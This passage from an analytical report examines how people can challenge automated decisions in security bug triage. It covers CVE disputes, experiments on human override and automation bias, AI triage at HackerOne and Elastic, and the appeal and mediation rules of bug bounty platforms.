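These duties apply to the flaw, whatever happened to the report. If a manufacturer's software merges B into A by mistake, the manufacturer must still deal with B's flaw. This protects the library's users, whom most of the other rules leave out. B's reporter can also notify a CSIRT directly, which creates a record outside the manufacturer's queue. But neither the reporter nor the users get an appeal, and a manufacturer could defend a long wait for C by saying that it fixes more dangerous flaws first. Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity do not have manufacturers' duties, but a company that builds their library into a product does.

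The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, offers something more like an appeal, and not only in Europe. The organisations that assign CVE numbers, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), include many software makers, so a reporter may first have to argue with the company that rejected the report. The first version of the *CVE Record Dispute Policy* required the person disputing a record to send the CNA written reasons with evidence, such as engineering findings or issue-tracker entries. A second version has applied since July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. If the CNA and the reporter still disagree, the dispute can go to the organisation above the CNA, known as its Root.

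VulDB, a vulnerability database that is itself a CNA, says it marks its own record as disputed and adds the challenger's reasoning if a dispute succeeds, or withdraws the record if it is entirely wrong. The public can then see that experts disagree, which a private bounty queue does not offer reporters.

This procedure suits B well because the rules for counting vulnerabilities depend largely on whether someone can fix one flaw independently of another. If B's reporter can show that the program still fails after the fix for A, that is strong evidence that B needs its own number. A new number does not oblige anyone to fix B or pay for it, but a separate public record makes B much harder to ignore.

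C's reporter can instead ask MITRE, which runs a CNA of last resort. MITRE accepts requests directly from people who find vulnerabilities if the software maker is unwilling to request a number or they cannot reach it. MITRE must find the claim unique and valid, so someone would finally have to assess C. If the maker is a CNA, MITRE must also confer with it first. A maker that replies "we will get to it" may not count as unwilling, in which case C stays unassessed.

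The process can be slow and frustrating. The curl dispute described earlier took more than four months. The security company Plugin Vulnerabilities (2023) described trying to use the procedure for a WordPress plugin record that lacked the details needed to check the claim, and concluded that the process was broken. That is one company's experience under the old policy, but a reporter in B's position could easily wait longer for a ruling than an attacker would need to study the patch for A.

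## Experiments on human override and on appeals

Many laws that apply to automated decisions rely on a human reviewer to catch the machine's mistakes. A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. Experimenters can measure both failures because they have the correct answers, which a working agency usually doesn't have.

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of its yes-or-no decisions wrong. Reviewers correct a share *k* of those errors, but also reverse a share *m* of the decisions that were right. Review reduces the number of errors only if

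*ek* > (1 − *e*)*m*.

If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the share of its errors that reviewers catch (*k*) has to be more than 19 times the share of its correct decisions that they reverse (*m*). Reviewers who catch 60% of its errors will still do more harm than good if they reverse more than about 3% of its correct decisions. This assumes all errors are equally serious, which is often untrue. Even so, a high override rate is not evidence of good review, because people who disagreed with the machine at random would also have one.

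### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a machine despite signs that it is wrong. People may act on its bad advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts this with algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement even when evidence shows the algorithm is more accurate. Earlier studies it cites suggest that complex tasks and time pressure, both common in triage queues, may increase over-reliance. Having to answer to other people for a decision reduces over-reliance.

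In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested people in the Netherlands for automation bias and for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

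In the first study, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second study of 904 people found the same, but participants followed a prediction of poor performance more often when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had not tested officials before the scandal, so officials may never have had the bias. The study also tested for automation bias by comparing deference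 to an algorithm with deference to an expert, so it would miss the bias in somebody who defers too much to both.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

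Of these professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Even with the warning, participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Participants who decided alone favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against both women and Italians.

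Participants often overrode the AI, however. When it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

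### Security analysts and wrong verdicts

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested human override on something close to a real security queue. Bono works for Microsoft, whose agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 external security analysts each classified 25 real emails as malicious or harmless. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. An "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classified as malicious placed first. A "blind" group of 59 saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, without knowing that an AI had chosen it.

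The agent had classified all 93 emails in the pool correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes in its verdicts. Each queue contained one malicious email labeled harmless, with a plausible justification, and one harmless email labeled malicious. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

| Email | Control group correct | Aware group correct |
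|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent was right | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, and the agent was right | 65% | 86% |
| Malicious, but the agent cleared it | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless, but the agent flagged it | 52% | 46% |

Only the differences in the second and third rows are statistically significant. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, the share of analysts who missed it rose from 17% to 46%. A wrong "malicious" verdict had no clear effect. The aware group spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. But even the control group judged only about half of the wrongly flagged emails correctly, so human review would have left many false alarms in place.

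The order of the queue may explain part of the rise in missed emails. Aware analysts always reached the wrongly cleared email after the flagged ones, in sixth place or later, while control analysts could reach it at any point. Data from the blind group could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono's breakdown of the planted mistakes compares only the aware and control groups.

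Bono argues that analysts should not read the emails the agent clears, because they tend to agree with those decisions. Microsoft's product already closes these emails automatically. Skipping them accounts for most of the main result, that analysts working with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The figure was 3.1 times when Bono assumed a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails.

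To see what automatic closure gives up, suppose that 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, about the same share as in Microsoft's sample. Suppose also that the agent finds 80% of them and that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right, as in the trial. It then flags 120 emails and clears 880, including 24 malicious ones. Applying the trial's accuracy rates and reading times to the 880 cleared emails gives roughly the following results:

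| What analysts do with the cleared emails | Malicious emails found | False alarms | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them unread | 0 of 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Read them with the agent's verdict | 13 of 24 | 120 | 26 |
| Read them without the verdict | 20 of 24 | 300 | 35 |

(The paper gives reading times in seconds, but they match its total for the whole queue only if they are minutes.)

Analysts who read the cleared emails with the agent's verdict spend about two hours and raise about nine false alarms for every malicious email they find. Bono's scoring gave analysts four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so by that measure the false alarms would outweigh the extra malicious emails found. But a single email that lets an attacker into a company's network could easily do more harm than nine wasted investigations. Whether to close the emails unread depends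 on that harm, and analysts' tendency to agree with the agent is not enough to decide it.

Bono also claims that automatic closure offers these gains without reducing protection. With an agent that finds 80% of malicious emails, analysts using automatic closure would catch 70%, compared with 79% in the control group. Adjusting for analysts' experience narrows the gap to 4 points, which is not statistically significant. But the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8. The trial was too small to answer Bono's question of whether the catch rate would stay within about 3 points.

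*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied 58 people who were not professional security analysts. With help from an LLM, the 34 who checked emails for phishing raised fewer false alarms, and the 24 who looked for intrusions in network data missed fewer of them. But people accepted the LLM's answers more readily when it sounded confident, even if the answers were wrong, so a confident mistake could make their own errors worse.

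Each participant judged only three emails or two network samples with the LLM's help. Everyone in the intrusion study worked alone first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also old. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder for a non-expert to notice.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. Green examined 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. The promise of review still makes a flawed system look safe, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to defend, and can blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

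A software company could use human approval in this way with report B by having someone spend ten seconds approving each merge. The company could then tell B's reporter that a person had checked the decision. It might also argue that this approval took the merge outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

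One reply is that good oversight is possible but needs testing. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare staff who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. It also reports an original experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. This position is close to Green's, since both require evidence that review works. But the public justification Green calls for goes further, because an agency could have excellent reviewers and still be using an algorithm for something it should not automate.

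Another response is to expect less of individual reviewers. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, overseers under the EU AI Act will have to detect discriminatory outcomes as well as errors. A benefits officer who reads one claim at a time may notice a wrong address, but will probably not notice that one nationality's claims keep dropping down the list, because someone has to look at many decisions together to see that. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases.

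### Review designs that might help

**Deciding before seeing the AI's advice.** In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they used an AI's advice. One was to make them decide before seeing the advice. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the advice with an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so reviewers might try to get around them.

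For a merge, the reviewer could write down B's root cause before learning that the software had matched B with A. This would take longer, and Bono's figures suggest it could also produce more false alarms. An operator could limit both effects by hiding the software's verdict in only a random sample of cases. The sample would also show how often reviewers disagree with the software when they have not seen its verdict.

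People often miss things that rarely appear. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. As triage software improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

Airport security systems deal with this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A security team could similarly show reviewers pairs of old reports with different root causes, labeled as duplicates. This would keep reviewers alert and show how many wrong merges they catch.

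Measuring each reviewer separately would take many planted cases. If a reviewer caught 10 out of 20, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. With 100 cases it would be about 10 points, but reviewing them at half an hour each would take 50 hours. Measuring a whole team is more practical. No real person should be waiting for an answer on a planted case, which is easier to arrange with old bug reports than with benefit claims.

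**Giving opposing reasons.** Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to check factual claims. People relied too much on an LLM's explanation when it was wrong. Showing them one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false reduced this over-reliance, but made them less accurate when the single explanation had been right. Overall, people shown both arguments did no better than people using a search engine.

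Opposing reasons should work best when the reviewer can check them. For B, the software could point to the line that writes past the end of the buffer and the line that uses memory after releasing it. The reviewer could then see whether one fix would deal with both. Useful reasons against C's rank would be much harder to give, because they would have to cover the 399 reports ahead of it.

Trials that compare all three designs on the same queue are hard to find. An operator that can run only one of them should probably plant errors, because the results would also help it judge whether a later change to the review process worked.

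### From the laboratory to a working queue

Bono's analysts worked for less than an hour, with no backlog and no real attack to miss. They had a financial reason to be careful, and one in 20 of the emails that the agent had cleared was malicious. An analyst who has seen an agent make hardly any mistakes in six months of use would probably check its verdicts less closely. But long experience might also teach the analyst what kinds of email the agent gets wrong, and an experiment this short cannot show which effect is stronger.

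Better evidence is slow to arrive. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a controlled study with 40 participants, including 25 students acting as analysts, but leaves it to future work because of a lack of resources and ethics approval.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security operations centre. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted reports, and analysts made the final decision. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months of the study, after being briefed to treat its output as support for their own judgement. These conditions are closer to daily work than Bono's but probably favour careful review. Novices, or analysts who had to use the assistant, might check its output less closely.

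Participants in most override experiments also judge one case at a time, and people may behave differently when they review merges and rankings. Merging B into A implies that B needs no further attention, as a "not malicious" verdict does, and analysts in Bono's trial were much worse at catching mistakes in those verdicts. To find a mistaken merge, the reviewer would also have to open A and compare the two root causes.

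With a ranking, the reviewer may have nothing to reject. C is 400th in the queue, so nobody opens it and disagrees with its position. Bono's blind group followed the agent's order without knowing the queue had been ranked. Gaudeul and colleagues came closer to testing a ranking, but they asked people to compare only two applicants at a time.

### AppealMod

In most override experiments, the reviewer sees much the same information that the machine used. An appeal can add new evidence, so reviewers who are poor at spotting errors on their own might still correct them on appeal.

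In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested a new appeals process on r/pics, a Reddit forum with more than 29 million members. Volunteer moderators there can ban people permanently, but Reddit requires them to allow appeals. Under the existing process, a banned person could appeal with a single sentence, and a moderator might then have to search through that person's old posts and ask several questions.

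The experiment ran from April to August 2022 and covered 880 people who appealed bans. The researchers randomly assigned 438 to the ordinary process. A bot sent the other 442 a form with questions about which rule had led to the ban, why they had behaved as they did, and what they might do differently. They also had to say which of five sample comments the forum should allow. Moderators saw an appeal only after the person had completed the form, which typically took about five minutes.

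| | Ordinary process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |
| Share of the appeals they saw that moderators granted | 11% | 32% |

AppealMod cut the number of appeals that moderators saw by 70%. It also protected them from abuse, because 52 of the 57 people whose first message was toxic never finished the form. Moderators answered 80% of the appeals they saw, up from 60%, but only 24% of the people who appealed through AppealMod got an answer.

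The share of appeals granted nearly tripled, although the bans were no less accurate. The same thing happened in the earlier worked example, where a filing cost raised the overturn rate without changing the number of wrong decisions.

Atreja and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the number of appeals granted, but so few appeals succeeded that the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 5.5 points lower with AppealMod to about 2.5 points higher. Since the rate was 11% under the ordinary process, the form could have halved the number of successful appeals or raised it by about a fifth.

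Atreja and colleagues describe the people who gave up as either insincere or toxic, but the rating software classed the first messages of 259 of the 311 as not toxic. They acknowledge that they had no demographic information, and that people whose first language was not English may have found the form harder.

To test whether the form mainly deterred people who were likely to lose, the researchers trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from the first message. A predicted chance 10 percentage points higher went with 40% higher odds of finishing. The analysis also implies that about a third of people with a 50% chance of success would have given up. The form was a useful screen, but it probably led some people to abandon appeals they would have won.

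Winning an appeal on r/pics also did not necessarily mean that the ban was a mistake. Moderators told the researchers that they were more likely to grant appeals from people who apologised, so many successful appeals were probably acts of forgiveness. Moderators did sometimes find real mistakes, such as a ban by a colleague who had missed a joke. But the appeal form asked people what they had done wrong, which is hard to answer for someone who had done nothing wrong. A form asking for an input that still crashes the program after the fix for A would serve B's reporter better.

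In the pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they did not know why they had been banned, even though the original message gave a reason. The researchers then made people copy that reason into the form. People may miss an explanation because they did not read the message, so operators should check that people have understood their notices before adding more detail to them.

The experiment ended a few months before the release of ChatGPT, which can write the apology for people, so the same form would probably screen out fewer insincere appeals today.

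### Whether appeals make decisions seem fairer

An operator might offer appeals partly so that people will accept its decisions. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested this in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, an online experiment about content moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of their appeal designs made people see the decision as fairer or the system as more accountable, or increased their trust or feeling of control.

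Atreja and colleagues point out that the scenarios were hypothetical and that appeals could not change the unfavourable outcome. The experiment therefore shows how people react to losing an appeal, but not how they would react to winning one or to an appeals process that they knew corrected mistakes for other people. Many participants used the appeal to defend their behaviour or add context, and some questioned the moderation rules.

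Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) got a more positive result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. The 267 participants rated a loan decision process as fairer when applicants could contest the decision, but there was no evidence that human oversight affected their ratings. The two experiments' results may differ because it is easier to approve of a right to appeal than to feel satisfied after losing an appeal.

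In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred appeals with a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They considered human review with participation the fairest, partly because they thought it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome. In a queue with too few reviewers, people may have to choose between a human reviewer and a quick result. A reporter who waited four months for a personal hearing might have preferred a same-day automatic check that ran B's crashing input against the patched program.

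If appeals were judged by fairness ratings alone, an operator could also score well with a process that corrects nothing. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, raise the possibility that an algorithmic review would produce the same decision again. If B's appeal went back to the same software with the same two texts, the software would find the same distance and merge them again. B's reporter might appreciate being able to appeal, but the library's users would still be exposed to the flaw.

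## Observed practice in security triage

HackerOne, which handles curl's reports, uses software to close many bug reports before anyone reads them, but a person reviews the decision if the reporter objects. Other bounty platforms also review contested decisions, though on very different terms. Current figures on how often these challenges succeed are hard to find.

### Automatic closure at HackerOne

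According to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), HackerOne began receiving large numbers of AI-generated reports in February 2026, and by the third quarter it was receiving 130% more reports than a year earlier. Lee runs the company's operations, including triage and mediation. Between July and September, HackerOne phased in automatic closure of reports that its AI agents considered clear cases of spam, duplicates, "not applicable" reports or "informative" ones, which contain something useful but nothing that needs a prompt fix. The agents now process close to 50% of all reports.

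HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* sets out the steps. An agent reviews a new report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes, and does one of three things:

- It forwards the report to the team that validates flaws.
- It acts alone, if it has enough information and confidence, by closing the report or asking the reporter for more details.
- It leaves the report to a human analyst, who can see the agent's assessment.

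The agent posts under an account labelled as a bot, so a reporter can tell when software has closed their report. If the reporter then comments on the report, it goes back to a person. The client company can also reopen any closed report.

Commenting is about as easy as an appeal can get. B's reporter could write two sentences explaining how B's root cause differs from A's, and an analyst would have to look. But reporters with unsound complaints can comment just as easily, so HackerOne's analysts must spend hours on those too. HackerOne may be able to spare the hours because automatic closure saves so many.

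Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler verdicts, and that feedback from researchers who disagreed with decisions was one of the main reasons the agents improved. This feedback reveals only the mistakes that researchers notice and contest.

The agents' method for finding duplicates is more careful than the single similarity score that merged B into A. They search for earlier reports with similar words, meanings or technical details. According to HackerOne's *Agentic Duplicate Detection*, they then compare the vulnerability type, target, attack method and root cause. They would probably keep A and B apart if both reports stated their causes clearly. They also flag reports of flaws that the company fixed some time ago for investigation, since the fix may have been incomplete.

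The available accuracy figures are for suggestions made to human reviewers. HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* reports 80–95% "positive recommendation accuracy", which appears to mean that 5–20% of suggested duplicates were wrong. Reviewers were supposed to catch those errors. With the tool's help, the median time they spent checking a report for duplicates fell from 94 seconds to 62. Sixty-two seconds is long enough to see that two reports concern different web pages, but probably not to compare the root causes of two memory flaws.

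Some HackerOne clients use a related tool, *Agentic Signal Enrichment*, that only makes recommendations. A person must approve every closure, and researchers do not see the recommendation, although an AI-written comment may appear on their report. B's reporter might therefore know less about the software's role when a person approved the merge than when nobody reviewed it.

C's reporter has less to base a challenge on. HackerOne routes reports according to severity, the skills of available analysts and the researcher's past record, so C's wait depends partly on who sent it. In October, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours, but that figure would not include a critical flaw that the software had wrongly rated medium.

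### How often challenges succeed

The only reversal rate HackerOne appears to have made public dates from 2022. Chris Evans, then its chief hacking officer, said in TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes* that the company had ruled for hackers in 74% of "valid mediation requests" in 2021 and 2022. Mediation is the formal process for disputes that a hacker and a client cannot settle themselves.

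Researchers interviewed for the same article gave a very different account. Tommy DeVoss, who had earned more than $2 million on the platform, had not asked for mediation in three or four years because it "never once produced results". Katie Moussouris, HackerOne's former chief policy officer, doubted that any platform would take a firm stand against its own customers.

Both accounts could be accurate. The 74% covers only requests that HackerOne considered valid. If HackerOne had considered half of all requests valid and the rest had failed, hackers would have won 37% of the total. Evans also defined success as an outcome that meets industry standards, such as a correct severity rating or payment within a reasonable time, so hackers could win without getting a closed report reopened. The figure also excludes people who, like DeVoss, had given up on mediation.

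A rate from 2022 also can't be used to judge the agents that began closing reports in 2026. HackerOne could publish the share of automatically closed reports that draw a comment and the share that analysts then reopen. It already collects some of the relevant data, since clients get an analytics dashboard of disputes about their own programmes, according to its *Navigating Hacker Mediations*. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu describes tracking changed verdicts, reopened cases and wrong duplicate matches at the software company Splunk. Reporters would learn much more from those numbers than from a general claim of accuracy, though the numbers would still miss errors that nobody finds.

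### Elastic's triage agent

Elastic, which makes search and security software, published an unusually detailed account of its AI triage system in *Agents vs. agents*. The company received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so reading them all would have taken roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. Elastic says the AI system costs about $2 per report.

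The AI model Claude analyses each report in eight stages:

1. Summarise what the reporter claims.
2. Decide whether it is a real security problem or a misunderstanding of how the product works.
3. Identify a realistic attacker and ask whether the flaw would give them anything they do not already have.
4. Check that Elastic still supports the affected product and version.
5. Calculate a CVSS severity score.
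6. Work out whether a machine could reproduce the flaw.
7. Recommend reproducing it, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking for more information.
8. Re-examine the analysis for bias and for consistency with similar past reports.

A separate AI reviewer then scores the report before receiving the original analysis. If the two assessments fundamentally differ, the system stops and passes both to a human engineer. Otherwise, the system can try to reproduce a promising flaw on an isolated machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. It posts the results as an internal comment, and a person decides what to do.

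In tests, the reviewer caught problems in roughly 15% of cases. Elastic gives three examples, all of which involve being too generous to a report: inflated severity scores, failures to recognise that a product was working as designed, and too much trust in the reporter's own rating. The reviewer also checks "accept" recommendations more closely in categories where Elastic has rejected most past reports. A wrong rejection in one of those categories would look normal. Because Claude does both the analysis and the review, it may also repeat a mistake from the analysis in the review.

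Elastic's main result is 85% agreement between the system and human engineers on 764 past reports. On a separate sample of 300 reports, five rounds of changes raised accuracy from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. Precision is the share of accepted reports that are valid. A reporter needs to know the share of valid reports that the system rejects, which precision does not measure.

Neither agreement nor precision reveals it. Both of the following made-up results for 300 reports would give Elastic's final accuracy and precision:

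| | Few valid reports rejected | Many valid reports rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports accepted | 90 | 34 |
| Valid reports rejected | 6 | 32 |
| Invalid reports accepted | 42 | 16 |
| Invalid reports rejected | 162 | 218 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Precision | 68% | 68% |
| **Share of valid reports rejected** | **6%** | **48%** |

The system would reject few genuine flaws in the left-hand column, but almost half of them in the right-hand column. Elastic does not publish the figure that would show which case applies. It says that a test on its full archive of over 3,300 reports found more wrong rejections than expected for cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in somebody else's browser. The system had been too strict, so Elastic added examples from past cases and adjusted the thresholds.

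The scores probably also make the system look somewhat better than it is. Elastic studied every error in the 300-report sample, wrote new rules to prevent those errors, then tested the system on the same sample. It also calibrated the rules on its full archive, which probably includes the 764 reports. The test treats past human decisions as correct, so if an engineer wrongly rejected a report in 2023 and the software does the same today, the test counts the rejection as correct. Elastic plans to publish results from live use once it has enough of them.

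Analysts in Bono's trial missed far more malicious emails when the AI had cleared them. This weakens Elastic's argument that errors affect "efficiency, not safety" because a person reviews every report. An engineer who opens a report and finds a detailed argument for rejecting it may not assess the report independently.

The human decision also comes late, because only reports that HackerOne's AI marks for validation reach Elastic's system. HackerOne handles the rest, and its agents can close some of them on their own. In the same article, Elastic writes that it is not comfortable with AI closing bug reports autonomously, "and neither should you be". If HackerOne's agent wrongly closed B, no engineer at Elastic would see it unless B's reporter objected or somebody at Elastic looked for it.

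### Tests on past reports

In contrast to Elastic's worries about cross-site scripting (XSS), Zheng and colleagues found that general-purpose models accepted too many invalid reports from HackerOne's public archive. They got more consistent results by giving the models a list of common reasons for rejection and similar past cases. Elastic also found that its rules about past acceptance rates improved accuracy more than any other change. Giving a model a programme's past decisions helps it predict the next one, but the model also learns that programme's mistakes.

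In tests, models have tended to err towards caution when prioritising known vulnerabilities. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, asked four models to apply a decision method called SSVC to 384 real vulnerabilities. SSVC sets priorities using four questions rather than a calculated score: whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how far it threatens an organisation's work or people's wellbeing. The models did moderately well on some of these questions, but all four tended to overestimate risk.

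Feng and colleagues found the same tendency with CVSS scores, so changing the scoring method does not seem to remove it. Newer models may assess risk more accurately, but an operator would need to check this on its own queue, including the reports ranked near the bottom.

### Appeals over duplicates

Intigriti, a Belgian bug bounty platform, has the most useful test for report B. It tells clients who are in doubt to ask whether the fix for the earlier report would also have fixed the later one. B's reporter can answer that by running their crashing input against the patched program.

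According to Intigriti's *The AI impact*, the company's software can suggest that a report looks invalid, but a human triager decides. Reporters who disagree can comment on the report or ask for mediation. A mediator from outside the triage team then investigates, which should make it easier to admit that the triage team was wrong. Intigriti does not mediate over reports closed more than three months ago.

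B's reporter could lose the challenge because of that deadline. If the software merges B in January and the patch for A comes out in May, the best evidence arrives a month too late. The reporter could still point to the two root causes before the deadline, but would have to persuade a mediator to analyse the code. For duplicates, it would make more sense to start the three months when the earlier report's fix becomes available.

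Intigriti bars reporters from publishing any part of their report elsewhere during a dispute, and may ban them from a programme if they do. The rule is sensible while a flaw is secret and unpatched, because publicity would help attackers. It is harder to defend after the company has published a patch for one flaw and insists that it also fixed the one in dispute. If the company is right, the details of the disputed flaw should no longer be dangerous. If it is wrong, users of the affected library need to know, and the reporter is best placed to tell them.

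If Intigriti sides with a reporter and the client will not pay a fitting amount within 30 days, Intigriti pays some compensation itself. Under terms from July 2025, it would pay up to €250 for a medium-severity flaw and up to €1,000 for an exceptional one. This gives the mediator some power to act without the client's consent. But the payment only compensates the reporter, and the flaw stays in the code until the client agrees to fix it.

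**Cantina.** Cantina, a platform that also runs contests, does not tell reporters which earlier finding theirs supposedly duplicates. Rao explains in *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree* that Cantina stands by its duplicate decisions but will review one if the reporter has new proof, such as a different cause or method of attack, or technical detail that the first report lacked. B's reporter cannot know what was in the original report, so they can describe B's cause as clearly as possible and hope that it differs from the original's.

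Reporters also have to choose the right form. The article on duplicates tells them to open a support ticket, but a ticket does not start mediation. According to Rao in *How do I dispute a finding?*, mediation is available only for findings that the reporter has set to "Disputed". If the button for setting that status is missing, the platform considers the review finished. Cantina confirms that reporters can dispute duplicates, so B's reporter can get to mediation if they find the button before it disappears.

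HackerOne lets each client decide whether the second person to report a flaw can read the first report or only learn its number, according to HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*. Reporters who are denied access cannot get it through mediation, because the company no longer adds outside researchers to original reports, citing security and privacy. Yet in the model request in HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, the reporter says that their report concerns a different target and has a broader impact than the original, which would be difficult to write without having seen both reports.

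HackerOne also offers mediation only to people with a positive "signal", its measure of the quality of a person's past reports. Closing a report as invalid can lower the reporter's signal, so a wrong closure could help disqualify them from challenging it. Newcomers are most at risk because they have no good past reports to offset the mistake. They can still get a human to review an automatic closure by commenting on it, but they cannot go to mediation if the reviewer upholds it.

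For people who qualify, HackerOne first asks the client to try to resolve the dispute within three business days. Its mediators have technical backgrounds and can recommend a different outcome, but they mostly rely on persuasion. HackerOne can also pay a reporter from its discretionary Make It Right Fund. Evans told TechTarget that the fund had paid out $38,650 in 2022 by late that year.

Companies that use a bug bounty platform may send a reporter who disputes a decision back to the platform. GitLab's support staff use *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* to tell reporters that support cannot review a triage decision again or override it. This keeps two teams from giving different answers. But if HackerOne's mediators then defer to GitLab's security team, the reporter may never find out who made the decision.

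Bugcrowd uses machine learning and human checks to identify duplicate reports, according to its *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*. Its *Making an Appeal on a Submission* lists "Duplicate" among the reasons for appealing a decision, which a different member of the triage team then reviews. Reporters can appeal once per report, within a year of submitting the report. The appeal feature was still in beta testing in September 2025, so not everyone could use it.

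Reporters can also use Bugcrowd's *Request a Response* to ask the triage team or the client to reconsider a decision. They get two requests per report, including any they withdraw. B's reporter would do well to save one until the patch for A comes out.

Another Bugcrowd rule could help even more. According to *Assigning Submission Statuses*, a new report cannot be a duplicate of one that the client has already resolved. If someone can still reproduce the problem, Bugcrowd treats the fix as incomplete and the report as new and eligible for a reward. B's reporter could therefore resubmit after the patch, with the crash as proof, and would not need to see A or argue about it. But attackers can also start studying the patched function on the day the patch comes out.

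| Platform | Who takes a second look | Deadline | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne comment | A person, after an automatic closure | None stated | None stated |
| HackerOne mediation | Mediation team | 3 months after closure | Reporter needs a positive signal |
| Intigriti mediation | A mediator from outside triage | 3 months after closure | No outside disclosure |
| Bugcrowd appeal | A different triager | 1 year after submission | One per report |
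| Cantina ticket | Triage team | None stated | Reporter needs new proof |

Bugcrowd's one-year deadline gives the most time to anyone waiting for a patch, Intigriti's mediator is the most clearly independent, and HackerOne's comment option is the easiest to use. Ideally, B's reporter would have all three, as well as a way to compare B with A. None of these routes is open to the library's users.

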